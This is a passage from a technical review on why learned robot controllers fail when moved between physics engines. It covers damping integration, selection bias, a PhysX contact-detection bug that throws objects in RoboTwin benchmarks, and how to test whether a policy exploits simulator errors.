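where M, c and f are the values that the training engine would compute, and τ_gap collects everything that the other engine does differently. It depends on the robot's state, for example on whether a foot is touching the ground. Randomizing masses and friction during training varies τ_gap, but only within the forms that the training engine's own equations allow. No choice of mass or friction coefficient makes a rigid floor yield like a soft one. Cha and colleagues therefore replaced most of the randomization with torques of up to 50 N·m from small neural networks with random weights,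 drawn afresh for each training episode. Policies trained this way stayed upright for the full 60 seconds on the modified ground in all three training runs.

### Integrator and timestep

The timestep alone can make a controller fail, as happened with Giovanni and Yin's walker in every engine they tested. It is much less clear that differences in time integration explain why policies fail when the engine changes.

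A reward's benefit can also shrink when the engine changes. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with a reward that adjusts its penalties during training to make the robot walk more smoothly. In one training run, joint accelerations were 59.5% lower than with a competing method, Prompt2Policy. In Isaac Lab, which runs on PhysX, the reduction was only 2.2%, and it was about 1% even after they multiplied the weight of the smoothness term by 50 or 60. They attribute the smaller reduction mainly to differences in physics integration.

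Fu and colleagues retrained the policy in MuJoCo with a timestep of 1/60 second, and joint accelerations rose nearly fivefold. This experiment changed the timestep but not the integrator, and it didn't involve PhysX. They identify the direct test, training in Isaac Lab at MuJoCo's timestep, as future work.

The experiment also measures the wrong quantity. In the original run, the average joint acceleration was 424 with Prompt2Policy and 171 with the new reward, a reduction of about 60%. If a longer timestep multiplied both by five, the percentage reduction would be the same. Showing that a longer timestep removes the benefit would require comparing the two methods at that timestep.

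Most importantly, the new reward may have had little benefit even in MuJoCo. When Fu and colleagues repeated the MuJoCo comparison with three random seeds, the reduction was 7.2%, with a p-value of 0.45. If the new reward had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear almost half the time. This removes the main reason to look to the engines for an explanation of why the benefit disappeared in the second one.

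They also tried their reward on a different robot, the Unitree G1, in another engine. The reward included a bonus for staying upright, which applied only while the torso was at least 1.1 m above the ground. The G1's torso is only 0.793 m high when it stands, so it never received the bonus. Correcting the threshold made the bonus work, but the benefit still didn't appear. People often copy constants like this one when they switch engines, so a failure that looks like a difference in physics may come from a copied constant.

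### Joint damping

Damping is the candidate cause that is easiest to work out by hand. As with the finger dampers in the 2015 grasp test, the outcome depends on whether the engine treats the damping explicitly or implicitly. Take a light finger or foot joint with an inertia I of 0.001 kg·m², a damping B of 0.5 N·m·s/rad and a timestep h of 5 ms. Then

hB/I = 0.005 × 0.5 / 0.001 = 2.5

explicit: v′ = (1 − 2.5) v = −1.5 v
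implicit: v′ = v / (1 + 2.5) ≈ 0.29 v

With the explicit update, a joint turning at 1 rad/s turns at −1.5 rad/s after one step, then at 2.25, then at −3.4. After ten steps (a twentieth of a second), it is spinning at about 58 rad/s, driven only by its own damper. With the implicit update, the joint has almost stopped after three steps. The implicit result settles, but it isn't accurate either, because the exact solution leaves only 8% of the speed after one step.

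A policy trained with the implicit update will fail in the explicit engine, whatever it has learned, because the joint no longer follows the policy's commands. The user may not notice that anything has changed, since the inertia, damping and timestep are the same in both engines.

The same change can happen without switching engines. Many robot controllers compute a motor torque from the distance to a target angle, minus a damping gain times the joint's speed. If the user's program computes this torque and passes it to the engine, the engine holds it fixed for the whole step, so the damping is explicit even if the engine's built-in joint damping is implicit.

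Armature reduces the problem by adding inertia. With an armature of 0.005 kg·m², the joint above has a total inertia of 0.006, and hB/I falls to 0.42. The explicit update then multiplies the speed by 0.58 and the implicit one by 0.71, so the joint settles under both and the two engines roughly agree. This may be why *SKooP*'s policy failed in MuJoCo with zero armature but not with small positive values, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

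Domain randomization can instead make a joint unstable. Muratore and colleagues warn that low masses quickly lead to stiff equations that may need an implicit integrator. Suppose the inertia is 0.0015 kg·m². Each explicit update then multiplies the speed by −0.67, and the joint rattles briefly before it settles. If randomization lowers the mass to 60% of its normal value, the lowest in Cha and colleagues' training range, the inertia drops to 0.0009 kg·m² and the factor becomes −1.78. The joint's speed then grows with every update, and the policy trains on an unstable simulation.

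### Selection by the optimiser

As in the earlier example of ten equally good policies, picking the highest score favours policies that the engine scores too highly. The size of the effect depends on the number of policies and how inaccurate the scores are.

Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good, and that the engine's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. On average, the highest score will be about 3.2 s above the policies' true value, because about one draw in a thousand from a normal distribution lies more than 3.1 s above the mean. If the true value is 100 points and s is 5 points, the highest score will average about 116.

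The same winning policy scores only 100 on average, a loss of 16 points, in a second engine whose errors are just as large but independent of the first engine's. The loss grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 s for the best of 10 to 4.9 s for the best of a million.

This is the simulation optimization bias in its simplest form. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore and two co-authors present SPOTA, an algorithm that trains a policy under many random settings of masses, friction and other parameters, and stops once its estimate of the remaining bias is low enough. They tested it on two fairly simple physical systems, and the policies ran on the real hardware without further training.

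The later review by Muratore and colleagues reports that the bias shrinks on average as the number of simulated settings grows. It also shrinks in the model above, where averaging each policy's score over four settings with independent errors halves the spread of the errors, so the winner looks only 1.6 s better than it is. However, the estimate applies to targets from the same distribution as the training settings. A different engine lies outside that distribution, and averaging over settings can't remove an error that the training engine's contact solver makes in all of them.

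The errors of different policies aren't independent either. Two policies that walk almost alike land their feet in almost the same way, so the engine's errors in their scores are almost equal. Suppose all 1,000 policies share three quarters of the variance of the errors. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it can't affect which policy wins. The rest has a spread of s/2, so the winner looks only 1.6 s better than the average policy instead of 3.2 s. The shared part can still raise or lower the score when the engine changes, but that comes from the difference between engines, not from selection.

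Reinforcement learning can also do much worse than the model predicts, because it changes the policy little by little in whatever direction raises the score, instead of choosing from a fixed list. If stamping harder makes the engine return slightly too much energy, stamping even harder may return more, and training will keep going in that direction. The final error can be far larger than that of a typical policy, so 3.2 s is not an upper limit.

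Finally, two engines may share an error, and a policy that profits from it then keeps its high score in both.

If selection is the main influence, policies should on average do worse in a new engine at whatever training rewarded. Most transfer results fit this, but the B1 policy followed forward commands more closely in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym, and *SKooP*'s policy also tracked linear speed more closely in MuJoCo. Selection can't have been the main influence on those measurements, though it may still have affected others.

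### Small errors in a closed loop

These differences don't have to be large at any one moment. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* ran an open-loop test, with actions fixed in advance, on the hopper in DART and MuJoCo. The hopper started in the same state and received the same sequence of random actions in both engines, but its torso and foot ended up in notably different positions.

A policy works in a closed loop. It observes the result of each action and reacts to it, which can shrink an error or enlarge it. Let e be the distance between the robot's position in the new engine and where it would have been in the old one. Suppose that in each step the new engine adds an error δ, and that the robot's dynamics and the policy's reaction together multiply the existing error by a:

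e′ = a e + δ

If a policy acts 50 times a second and the engines differ by δ = 1 mm at each step, then with a = 0.9 the error levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 mm. With a = 1.05, the same δ produces an error of 21 cm after one second, and the robot falls soon afterwards.

The value of a also depends on where the robot is. Suppose the policy corrects errors of up to 30 mm, with a = 0.9, but was not trained on larger ones, where a rises to 1.05. At δ = 1 mm, the error levels off at 10 mm and the policy seems to transfer perfectly. At δ = 4 mm, the error would level off at 40 mm if a stayed at 0.9, but it passes 30 mm after 14 steps and then grows until the robot falls. Transfer results often look like this, with some policies nearly unaffected by a new engine and others failing immediately.

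Cha and colleagues' humanoid tests give some evidence for the role of feedback. The robots started from the same positions on the same modified ground and differed only in their training. The policies trained with domain randomization fell within six seconds. Of the three trained with randomly drawn forces and motor strengths, one fell after 12 seconds, one fell after 52 and one lasted the full minute. The policies trained with random neural-network torques all lasted the full minute. Since only some policies fell, the change in the physics can't by itself account for a fall.

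Compounding also makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. By the time a robot falls, its joint angles, contacts and motor torques all differ from those in the training engine, whichever differed first. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare the engines over the first few timesteps, or change the suspected differences back to match the training engine, one at a time, until the robot stays up.

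## Can a single contact error decide whether a policy succeeds?

Yes, a large contact error can ruin an attempt in a single timestep, whereas small errors can build up over many timesteps until a robot falls. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* documents a case in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX 5.3.1 with a 4 ms timestep. A policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one timestep, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The 10 g can gained 2.4 joules, enough to throw it about 25 m straight up.

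The auditors wrote a program called SimuGuard to find such episodes and test what caused them. The two policies they studied most closely were LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with its actions, and HyVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions.

### How PhysX reports an overlap that does not exist

PhysX builds a hollow object such as a basket from many small convex pieces and, according to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, detects contacts for each piece independently. In one RoboTwin scene, the can has 22 pieces and the basket has 54, which makes 1,188 possible pairs. A false contact between any one pair could throw the can.

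To find the distance between two pieces, PhysX uses an algorithm called GJK. It subtracts one shape from the other, so that the distance between them becomes the distance from a single combined shape to the origin. It then searches that shape with a small set of points, such as the corners of a triangle, adding points nearer the origin and dropping those it no longer needs. If the three corners lie almost on a line, the triangle is degenerate and has no reliable perpendicular direction, so the code uses a line segment instead. PhysX 5.3.1 tests for this with

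|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

where ab and ac are two edges of the triangle in metres, and |ab × ac| is twice its area. For a right triangle whose two short sides are 1.8 cm long,

|ab × ac|² = (0.018 × 0.018)² ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷.

This is below the threshold, so the code rejects the triangle, even though its corners are far from lying on a single line. The test goes wrong because its left side is proportional to the fourth power of the triangle's size, while the threshold is fixed. Halving the lengths makes the left side 16 times smaller.

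After rejecting a triangle, GJK can stop early and return points that are not the closest. For the can, it returned a distance of 26.95 mm between pieces 21.1 mm apart. Stopping early also skips the check that would have discarded the pair as too far apart. The contact code then picks the faces containing the two points, and one of these faces can be on the far side of its piece. When it is, PhysX measures from that face and reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap. For example, if the can is 15 mm from a wall piece that is 6 mm thick, PhysX reports an overlap of 21 mm.

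Across 99 artifacts in the can task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm. Removing this within one timestep takes a speed of

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s.

The auditors measured a velocity change of 4.36 m/s. The calculation gives only the rough size of the effect. For the can in the opening example, which had a reported overlap of 27.5 mm, it gives 6.9 m/s, but the can left at 22 m/s.

A shorter timestep would not help, because a false overlap depends on the bodies' shapes, not on how far they move between contact checks. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in 1 ms would take a speed of 21.5 m/s. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies created in an overlapping state may "explode" because PhysX tries to separate them in a single timestep. It recommends limiting the speed at which the engine separates bodies, but it doesn't mention that the overlap may be false.

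### Testing the cause

The auditors ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the objects' recorded positions. It reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, four from the can task and 16 from a bowl-stacking task. PhysX 5.4.0 had lowered the threshold from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁴⁶. The lower threshold rejects a right triangle only if its short sides are under about 0.35 mm. With it, all 20 false contacts disappeared and four real contacts kept their depth.

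They then changed only this threshold in the simulator and ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which are given every object's exact position. Of 60 runs on the can task, 18 contained an artifact with the old threshold and one with the new. On the bowl task, the number fell from six to none. Because these demonstrations involve no learning, their artifacts can't come from flaws in a learned policy.

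The error also depends on earlier timesteps. PhysX stores contact points between steps in a "persistent contact manifold", and GJK starts its next search from them. In the opening example, the false contact appeared only because of points stored five steps earlier. When the auditors switched this storage off and replayed the 37 can episodes that contained an artifact, only two still had one. *PhysX Best Practices*, a guide for users of the O3DE game engine, suggests the same change for objects that intersect terrain and might "rocket into space".

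### The same can in PhysX and MuJoCo

A stress test measured how the engines respond to an overlap, separately from whether the overlap is real. The auditors placed the can at rest at 300 positions in and around the basket, with no robot, and simulated each for half a second. In 288 of them, the can initially overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. PhysX and MuJoCo used the same collision pieces, masses and 4 ms timestep. A can counted as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

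| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
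| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

More solver iterations usually make a simulation more accurate, but here they nearly doubled the can's exit speed. The solver had to remove the overlap at once, and more iterations brought it closer to doing so, which threw the can out faster.

MuJoCo's soft contacts removed the overlap over about 39 ms by default, against 2.6 ms for PhysX. But the gap between PhysX's 91% of cans thrown and MuJoCo's 5% also reflects the settings. One PhysX setting reduced its share to zero, while shortening MuJoCo's contact time constant raised its share from 5% to 42%. The 42% also depends on the distance cut-off, because the typical can in that test left fast enough to count as thrown but moved 3.8 cm, just short of the required 4 cm.

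The engine still limits which settings a user can choose. MuJoCo rejects time constants shorter than two timesteps, so 8 ms is the hardest contact it allows at a 4 ms timestep. When the auditors disabled this check and tried 4 ms and 1 ms, the simulation diverged. Bullet can behave like either engine, depending on its error reduction parameter. When the can started 20 mm deep in the basket floor, it left at 1.02 m/s with Bullet's default error correction and at 10.22 m/s with the parameter raised to 0.8. MuJoCo's default gave 1.05 m/s in the same test.

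The overlaps in the stress test were real, so the test doesn't measure how often each engine reports false ones. MuJoCo also reports false overlaps. In a task from LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, a robot puts a mug in a microwave. MuJoCo reported that the mug overlapped a plate of the microwave by 242.8 mm, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s and the attempt failed. Removing the reported overlap in one of LIBERO's 2 ms timesteps would have required a speed of 121 m/s, so soft contact greatly reduced the effect of the error but didn't prevent the failure.

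PhysX can also throw objects when the contact is real. The auditors ran 13 difficult collision scenes in PhysX, MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, a slower simulator that guarantees that bodies never intersect. In one scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. PhysX let the cubes overlap by 32 mm and then threw the light one out at 63 m/s, while in Rigid IPC the light cube came to rest. Lowering the threshold made no difference, because the cubes really did overlap. Neither MuJoCo nor Rigid IPC produced such an error in any of the 13 scenes.

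### Finding artifacts and replaying them

SimuGuard records every object's motion and contacts at each timestep and looks for artifacts in three stages:

1. It looks for an object whose velocity jumps by 0.35 m/s or more in a single 4 ms timestep, that is then moving at over 0.5 m/s, and that was touching something no more than 40 ms earlier. Within 240 ms, the object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly freely or keep hitting its container violently.
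2. It removes motion that gravity can explain. An object that has fallen 20 cm moves at about 2 m/s, so SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object exceeds 1.5 times that speed.
3. It removes motion that the robot passed on through another object, such as bread in a basket that the robot pushes.

Five robotics engineers rated video clips from the can task without knowing where each clip came from. They judged 37 of the 40 events SimuGuard detected physically implausible, and none of the 20 comparison clips. SimuGuard was much less accurate on two other PhysX benchmarks, where only 26% of its checked flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo were real artifacts. A person would have to check its flags on those benchmarks before counting them as engine errors.

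To test whether an artifact decided an outcome, the auditors replayed the episode with one setting changed. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded motor commands from the first timestep, because PhysX can't save all the contact information it carries from step to step, so restarting from a state saved just before the artifact doesn't work. NVIDIA also recommends restarting from the beginning to get repeatable results. In a check of 96 failed episodes, the replays matched every recorded position to the last digit. The auditors could therefore change a setting 0.1 seconds before an artifact and know that nothing else had changed. Because the motor commands were recorded, however, the policy could not react to the new outcome.

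### Four ways to score the same policy

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks where the robot puts objects into thin-walled containers. On these tasks, LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes, and artifacts appeared in 40 of those failures and in 19 of its 216 successes. On the other 45 tasks, artifacts appeared in only 12 of its 146 failures. An artifact in a failed episode may not have caused the failure, so the auditors compared four success rates for the five tasks.

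| Score | Treatment of episodes with artifacts | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded result | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Replay the recorded commands with a brief limit on the thrown object's separation speed | The policy would have acted the same way | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Drop them | They were as hard as the other episodes | 98.0% | 95.6% |
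| Closed loop | Run the policy again with the limit always on | The limit changes nothing else that matters | 87.1% | 78.4% |

When LingBot-VA's 59 episodes with artifacts were replayed, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, for a success rate of (216 + 21 − 10)/260 = 87.3%. Excluding all 59 episodes gives (216 − 19)/(260 − 59) = 98.0%. If the artifacts could have changed the result of any of the 59 episodes but of no others, the true rate could be anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%.

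Repairing the engine provides the best check on these scores. In new runs, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes with the smaller threshold, against 89 with the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. Of the 83 starting scenes scored in both engines, LingBot-VA succeeded only in the repaired engine on eight and only in the original on two. If the repair had no effect on success, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence for a higher score is weaker than the evidence that the artifacts disappeared. HyVLA's larger sample is more convincing, with successes rising from 269 to 290 of 300.

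For both policies, exclusion came closer to the repaired engine's result than replay did. When no repair is available, the auditors still prefer the replay score as their best estimate because it keeps the policy's recorded actions. Exclusion probably worked well here because these policies rarely failed for any other reason. It may work less well for a policy that often places objects badly, if bad placements also cause more artifacts.

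Artifacts also affect which scenes a policy is tested on. RoboTwin uses a starting scene only if the scripted demonstration succeeds there first. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and the demonstration had an artifact in 16 of them. In 13 of those 16, the demonstration would have succeeded if the separation speed had been limited.

Contact errors can also change how policies rank. The auditors compared five models in simulation with the same models on a real two-armed robot. The original engine ranked HyVLA first, although it came fourth on the robot, and the rank correlation between simulation and reality was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the repaired engine the correlation was 0.97. That figure depends on a single episode, since HyVLA scored 94 out of 100 and the model just above it scored 95. Using HyVLA's rate over all 300 episodes, 96.7%, would swap the two and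 lower the correlation to about 0.87. That is still much higher than 0.40, but five models with 30 robot trials each are too few to establish the exact figure.

### Why a limit on separation speed lowered some scores

The seemingly easy fix of limiting the separation speed did more harm than the artifacts on some tasks. With a limit of 1 m/s throughout the run, LingBot-VA's successes at placing an object in a basket fell from 18 to 10 out of 20, and HyVLA's at placing bread in a basket fell from 20 to 14. LingBot-VA succeeded in all 20 attempts at the object task in the repaired engine, so removing the artifacts can't have caused its drop.

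The limit also applies to real contacts, including those between the gripper and the object. With a limit of 1 m/s and a 4 ms timestep, the engine can reduce an overlap by at most about 4 mm per step. A deeper overlap lasts for several steps, which could change how the object sits in the gripper or how it comes to rest. Unity has the same kind of limit, *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*. According to its documentation, very large values can cause instability, and values that are too small can keep objects from separating.

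This explanation is likely but untested, because the auditors did not trace the lost successes to particular contacts. They did show that a brief limit is much safer. When they applied it to one object for 0.3 seconds in 133 artifact-free episodes, no outcome changed.

### Upgrading PhysX does not remove every false contact

RoboDojo runs PhysX on a GPU, where different code detects contacts and the threshold isn't used. The auditors saved the state just before a test tube flew out of a rack, then continued the simulation from there on both the GPU and the CPU. On the GPU, PhysX detected a contact about 13 mm deep and the tube left the rack at 2.6 m/s. On the CPU, it detected no overlap and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. The false contact was again at a thin wall and pointed in the reverse direction, but the auditors have not traced the cause in the GPU code.

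The auditors found fewer artifacts on MuJoCo, with two in 400 episodes on LIBERO and five in 300 on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks. None threw an object faster than 1.6 m/s. The tasks and policies differ between benchmarks, so these counts aren't a fair measure of each engine's error rate.

### Do policies gain anything from these errors?

Most of these artifacts reduce the policy's reward, so their frequency is not evidence that policies exploit them. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 32% of the episodes with an artifact and in 98% of those without one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in an engine with this error might learn to keep objects away from thin walls, which would have no benefit in an engine without the error.

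Of the 19 successes with an artifact, 16 were on the can task, where a can may fly up and land back in the basket. When the auditors limited the separation speed in replays, 10 of the 19 failed. Some of these successes may have depended on the engine's error, or the recorded commands may no longer have suited the can's new position. Either way, they do not amount to an exploit, because LingBot-VA's overall score rose when the auditors repaired the engine.

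Objects that stick to an open gripper could cause false successes more directly. On RoboLab, a plate stuck to one finger of a fully open gripper and rose 10 cm with it, and a drill hung from a finger past the edge of the table. In a task that rewards lifting, such an object could count as lifted even though the robot was not holding it.

The auditors searched for these cases by flagging any episode in which, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. Of the 20 clips checked, ten showed an object stuck to the gripper or passing through it, and the other ten looked normal.

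Only five of the 179 flagged episodes succeeded, compared with 886 of all 4,800 episodes. Even if all five successes were false, they would make up less than 1% of the total successes. Leaving out the flagged episodes raised one policy's score from 28.1% to 29.2% and the other's from 8.8% to 9.1%, so sticking probably lowered these policies' scores more than it raised them.

However, the rule applies only after the gripper opens, so it misses normal-looking grasps in which a false contact helps a closed gripper hold an object that would otherwise slip. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, Isaac Sim 5.1 added an option that solves a robot's collision contacts last, to reduce problems with grippers penetrating objects. The RoboLab tests used version 5.0, so they can't show whether the option stops objects from sticking.

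## Which engine's errors do learned controllers exploit most readily?

The published cases don't show which of the five engines is easiest for learned controllers to exploit. The best-known cases come from MuJoCo, but so does much of the research on learned controllers. Hardly any of the reports test whether the controller exploited an engine error or found a clever movement that real physics allows. The clearest cases of exploitation come from other simulators.

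### How to test for an exploit

A surprising movement isn't necessarily an exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which doesn't require an engine error.

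Other surprises come from a badly chosen reward. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Falling would have scored just as well in a perfect engine, so Sims had to change the scoring. He let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

To show that a behaviour is an exploit, an investigator has to remove the suspected error and see how the reward changes. It helps to add up the energy first. A creature's mechanical energy (kinetic, gravitational and elastic) can rise only through work done by its motors or by an outside force. The motors' work is torque times joint speed, summed over time. Suppose a 10 kg creature jumps 1 m, which takes 98 joules. If its springs started out relaxed and its motors did 60 joules of work, at least 38 joules came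 from somewhere else.

An engine can conserve energy and still get momentum wrong. Without a gyroscopic term, the spinning board keeps its energy while its angular momentum changes direction, so momentum has to be checked separately. In flight, total angular momentum has to stay constant, and on flat ground the sideways force can't exceed the friction coefficient times the normal force.

The next step is to rerun the policy with one thing changed. This is usually a smaller timestep, which removes only some errors.

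| Engine error | Change that removes it | Does a smaller timestep remove it? | Does the energy sum reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator adds energy | Different integrator | Mostly | Yes |
| Deep overlap after a fast impact | Smaller timestep | Mostly | Yes, if the overlap throws the body out |
| Creep in soft friction | Harder friction or a no-slip pass | No | No |
| Friction too strong on the diagonal | Cone-shaped friction limit | No | No |
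| Missing gyroscopic term | Switching the term on | No | No |
| False overlap from the collision code | Repairing the code | No | Yes |

The rest of the set-up has to stay the same. The policy should still act at its original rate, because a policy trained to act 50 times a second may fail at 500 for reasons unrelated to the engine's accuracy. In ODE, the investigator also has to recompute ERP and CFM, or the smaller timestep will stiffen the contacts.

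A drop in reward may still come from overfitting, which retraining helps to separate from an exploit. Let J be the score in the original engine and J* the score in the corrected one, π the original policy and π′ the policy after retraining in the corrected engine. Then

J(π) − J*(π) = [J(π) − J*(π′)] + [J*(π′) − J*(π)]

The first bracket estimates how much of the reward is unavailable under the corrected physics, and the second estimates how much the policy can regain by retraining. If a policy scores 100 in the original engine, 40 after the correction and 90 after retraining, then about 10 points came from the exploit and 50 from overfitting. Results vary between retraining runs, so the estimate needs averages over many runs.

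Running the policy in a different engine is the weakest check, because it changes many things at once.

### MuJoCo

The best-known possible example is a cartwheeling cheetah in MuJoCo. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for forward speed. The learning algorithm, PETS, trains neural networks to predict the cheetah's motion, tests many sequences of actions on these predictions, and carries out the best one in MuJoCo. Zhang and colleagues used search algorithms to tune PETS's many settings, such as how far ahead to plan, which experts normally choose by hand.

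*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that some tuned agents in MuJoCo learned to cartwheel instead of run. The five best agents from the most successful search method scored around 50,000, and tuning improved on the hand-picked settings about tenfold. Some runs became so fast that the simulation stopped with an overflow error. The paper reproduces MuJoCo's warning of an unstable simulation about 40 seconds into the run.

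Lambert and colleagues call the cartwheel exploitative, but it isn't clear what it exploits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overflow to a bug in MuJoCo in one caption, and in another to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that lets the cheetah's speed grow without limit. Neither account of the cartwheel describes a rerun with a smaller timestep.

The cheetah could have reached such speeds without gaining energy from errors in MuJoCo, with help from unrealistically strong motors. A score of 50,000 over a 1,000-step episode is about 50 points per step, or an average speed of around 50 m/s if the reward is simply the speed. To average that over 40 seconds while accelerating steadily from rest, the cheetah would have to reach roughly 100 m/s. This takes an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², which is possible with a friction coefficient of 0.26, and 5,000 joules per kilogram, or an average of 125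 watts per kilogram. Simulated motors can deliver that power if their torque doesn't fall as the joints speed up.

MuJoCo can't have simulated the cheetah's cartwheels accurately. A body that rolls at 50 m/s on limbs half a metre long spins at about 100 rad/s, so with a timestep of 10 ms it turns 57 degrees between contact checks. Rerunning the simulation at a tenth of the timestep would test whether the cartwheel exploits the engine's errors. It does if the cheetah slows to an ordinary run and retraining doesn't restore its speed. If the cheetah keeps its speed, the cartwheel is a loophole in the reward and the motor model.

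In the same study, whether agents discovered such a behaviour depended on the search method. A cheetah has to stumble before it can learn to cartwheel. One method returned agents to an earlier checkpoint whenever their score dropped sharply, which undid the stumbles, and its agents reliably learned a fast run but not the cartwheel. Zhang and colleagues also found that when they reused settings that had changed during training, a new run did not give the same results. A single training run that finds no exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

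The other well-known case comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to climb in. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing.

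Box surfing came from the researchers' rule for how agents move, not from an engine error. The rule let an agent push itself in any direction even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold on to it and move the box too. A person can't do this, because the force that moves the person forward pushes the box back. MuJoCo correctly computed what the rule implied, and the same rule would have allowed box surfing in PhysX or Bullet. A momentum check would have flagged the behaviour, since the agent's push has no opposite force, but an investigator would still have had to trace it to the rule.

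Press coverage blurred this distinction. The Sociable quoted a tweet in which OpenAI described its agents as using tools "to break our simulated physics", and gave box surfing as an example. Baker and colleagues add that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation itself, but in that discussion they describe neither the errors nor a test. In a post about the project, OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine. These remarks are good evidence that experienced developers often run into the problem, but they don't show which part of MuJoCo is vulnerable.

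### Bullet

Unlike the MuJoCo cases, the evidence for Bullet includes a measurement on a real robot. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved gaits for a four-legged robot with eight joints, which they built from a kit and simulated in Bullet. Every motor followed a sine wave, and two numbers described the whole gait, one shifting the middle of each leg's swing and the other setting its width. The score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

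The best gait from each of ten search runs was tested on the robot. The gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in Bullet but only 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation was 55 mm in Bullet and 425 mm on the robot, so the robot probably walked fairly well with some gaits and hardly moved with others.

The gaits had only two parameters, so Mouret and colleagues could map nearly all of them. They tested 5,500 gaits in Bullet and ran 5,500 trials on the robot. The simulated map has four main peaks, where gaits cover long distances, but the real one seems to have only one important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map score highly in Bullet and very badly in reality. In another region, gaits cover more than 900 mm in both and look much the same in simulation as on the robot. Because Bullet was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, its scores alone would not steer a search away from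 the inaccurate ones.

The experiment suggests exploitation but doesn't prove it. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap between simulation and reality to contact models that can't reproduce slipping accurately, and to gaits so unstable that small errors grow. Such errors are exploited only if they improve a gait's simulated performance. The gaits that failed on the real robot might have travelled far in simulation because Bullet gave them too much grip. They might equally have suited the simulated robot and failed because the real motors or feet differ from the model. The team didn't correct Bullet and measure the gaits again. They also tested no other engine, so the results don't show whether Bullet misled the search more than ODE or MuJoCo would have. The version of Bullet they used is now at least 13 years old.

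To fix this, they made the search avoid gaits that Bullet simulates badly. Every 20 generations, they tried one gait on the real robot and measured how far its path differed from the simulated one. A simple predictor estimated this mismatch for all other gaits from the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. The search looked for gaits with a long distance and a small predicted mismatch. With about ten trials on the robot, it found gaits that performed about equally well in Bullet and in reality. These gaits covered more ground on the robot than those from any other method tested, though less than the best possible gait, which covers about 1,500 mm.

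According to Mouret and colleagues, many simulated robots jump unrealistically when they hit the ground. They suggest that a predictor could therefore learn to distrust any gait in which the body rises above a certain height. Such a filter can be useful even if nobody knows which error causes the jump.

### PhysX, ODE and Havok

PhysX has the best-documented contact errors of the five engines, but those errors mostly lowered the reward of the policies tested. Even objects sticking to an open gripper could explain very few successes. The policies also had little chance to learn to exploit the errors, because the auditors evaluated finished policies without training them further on the faulty physics.

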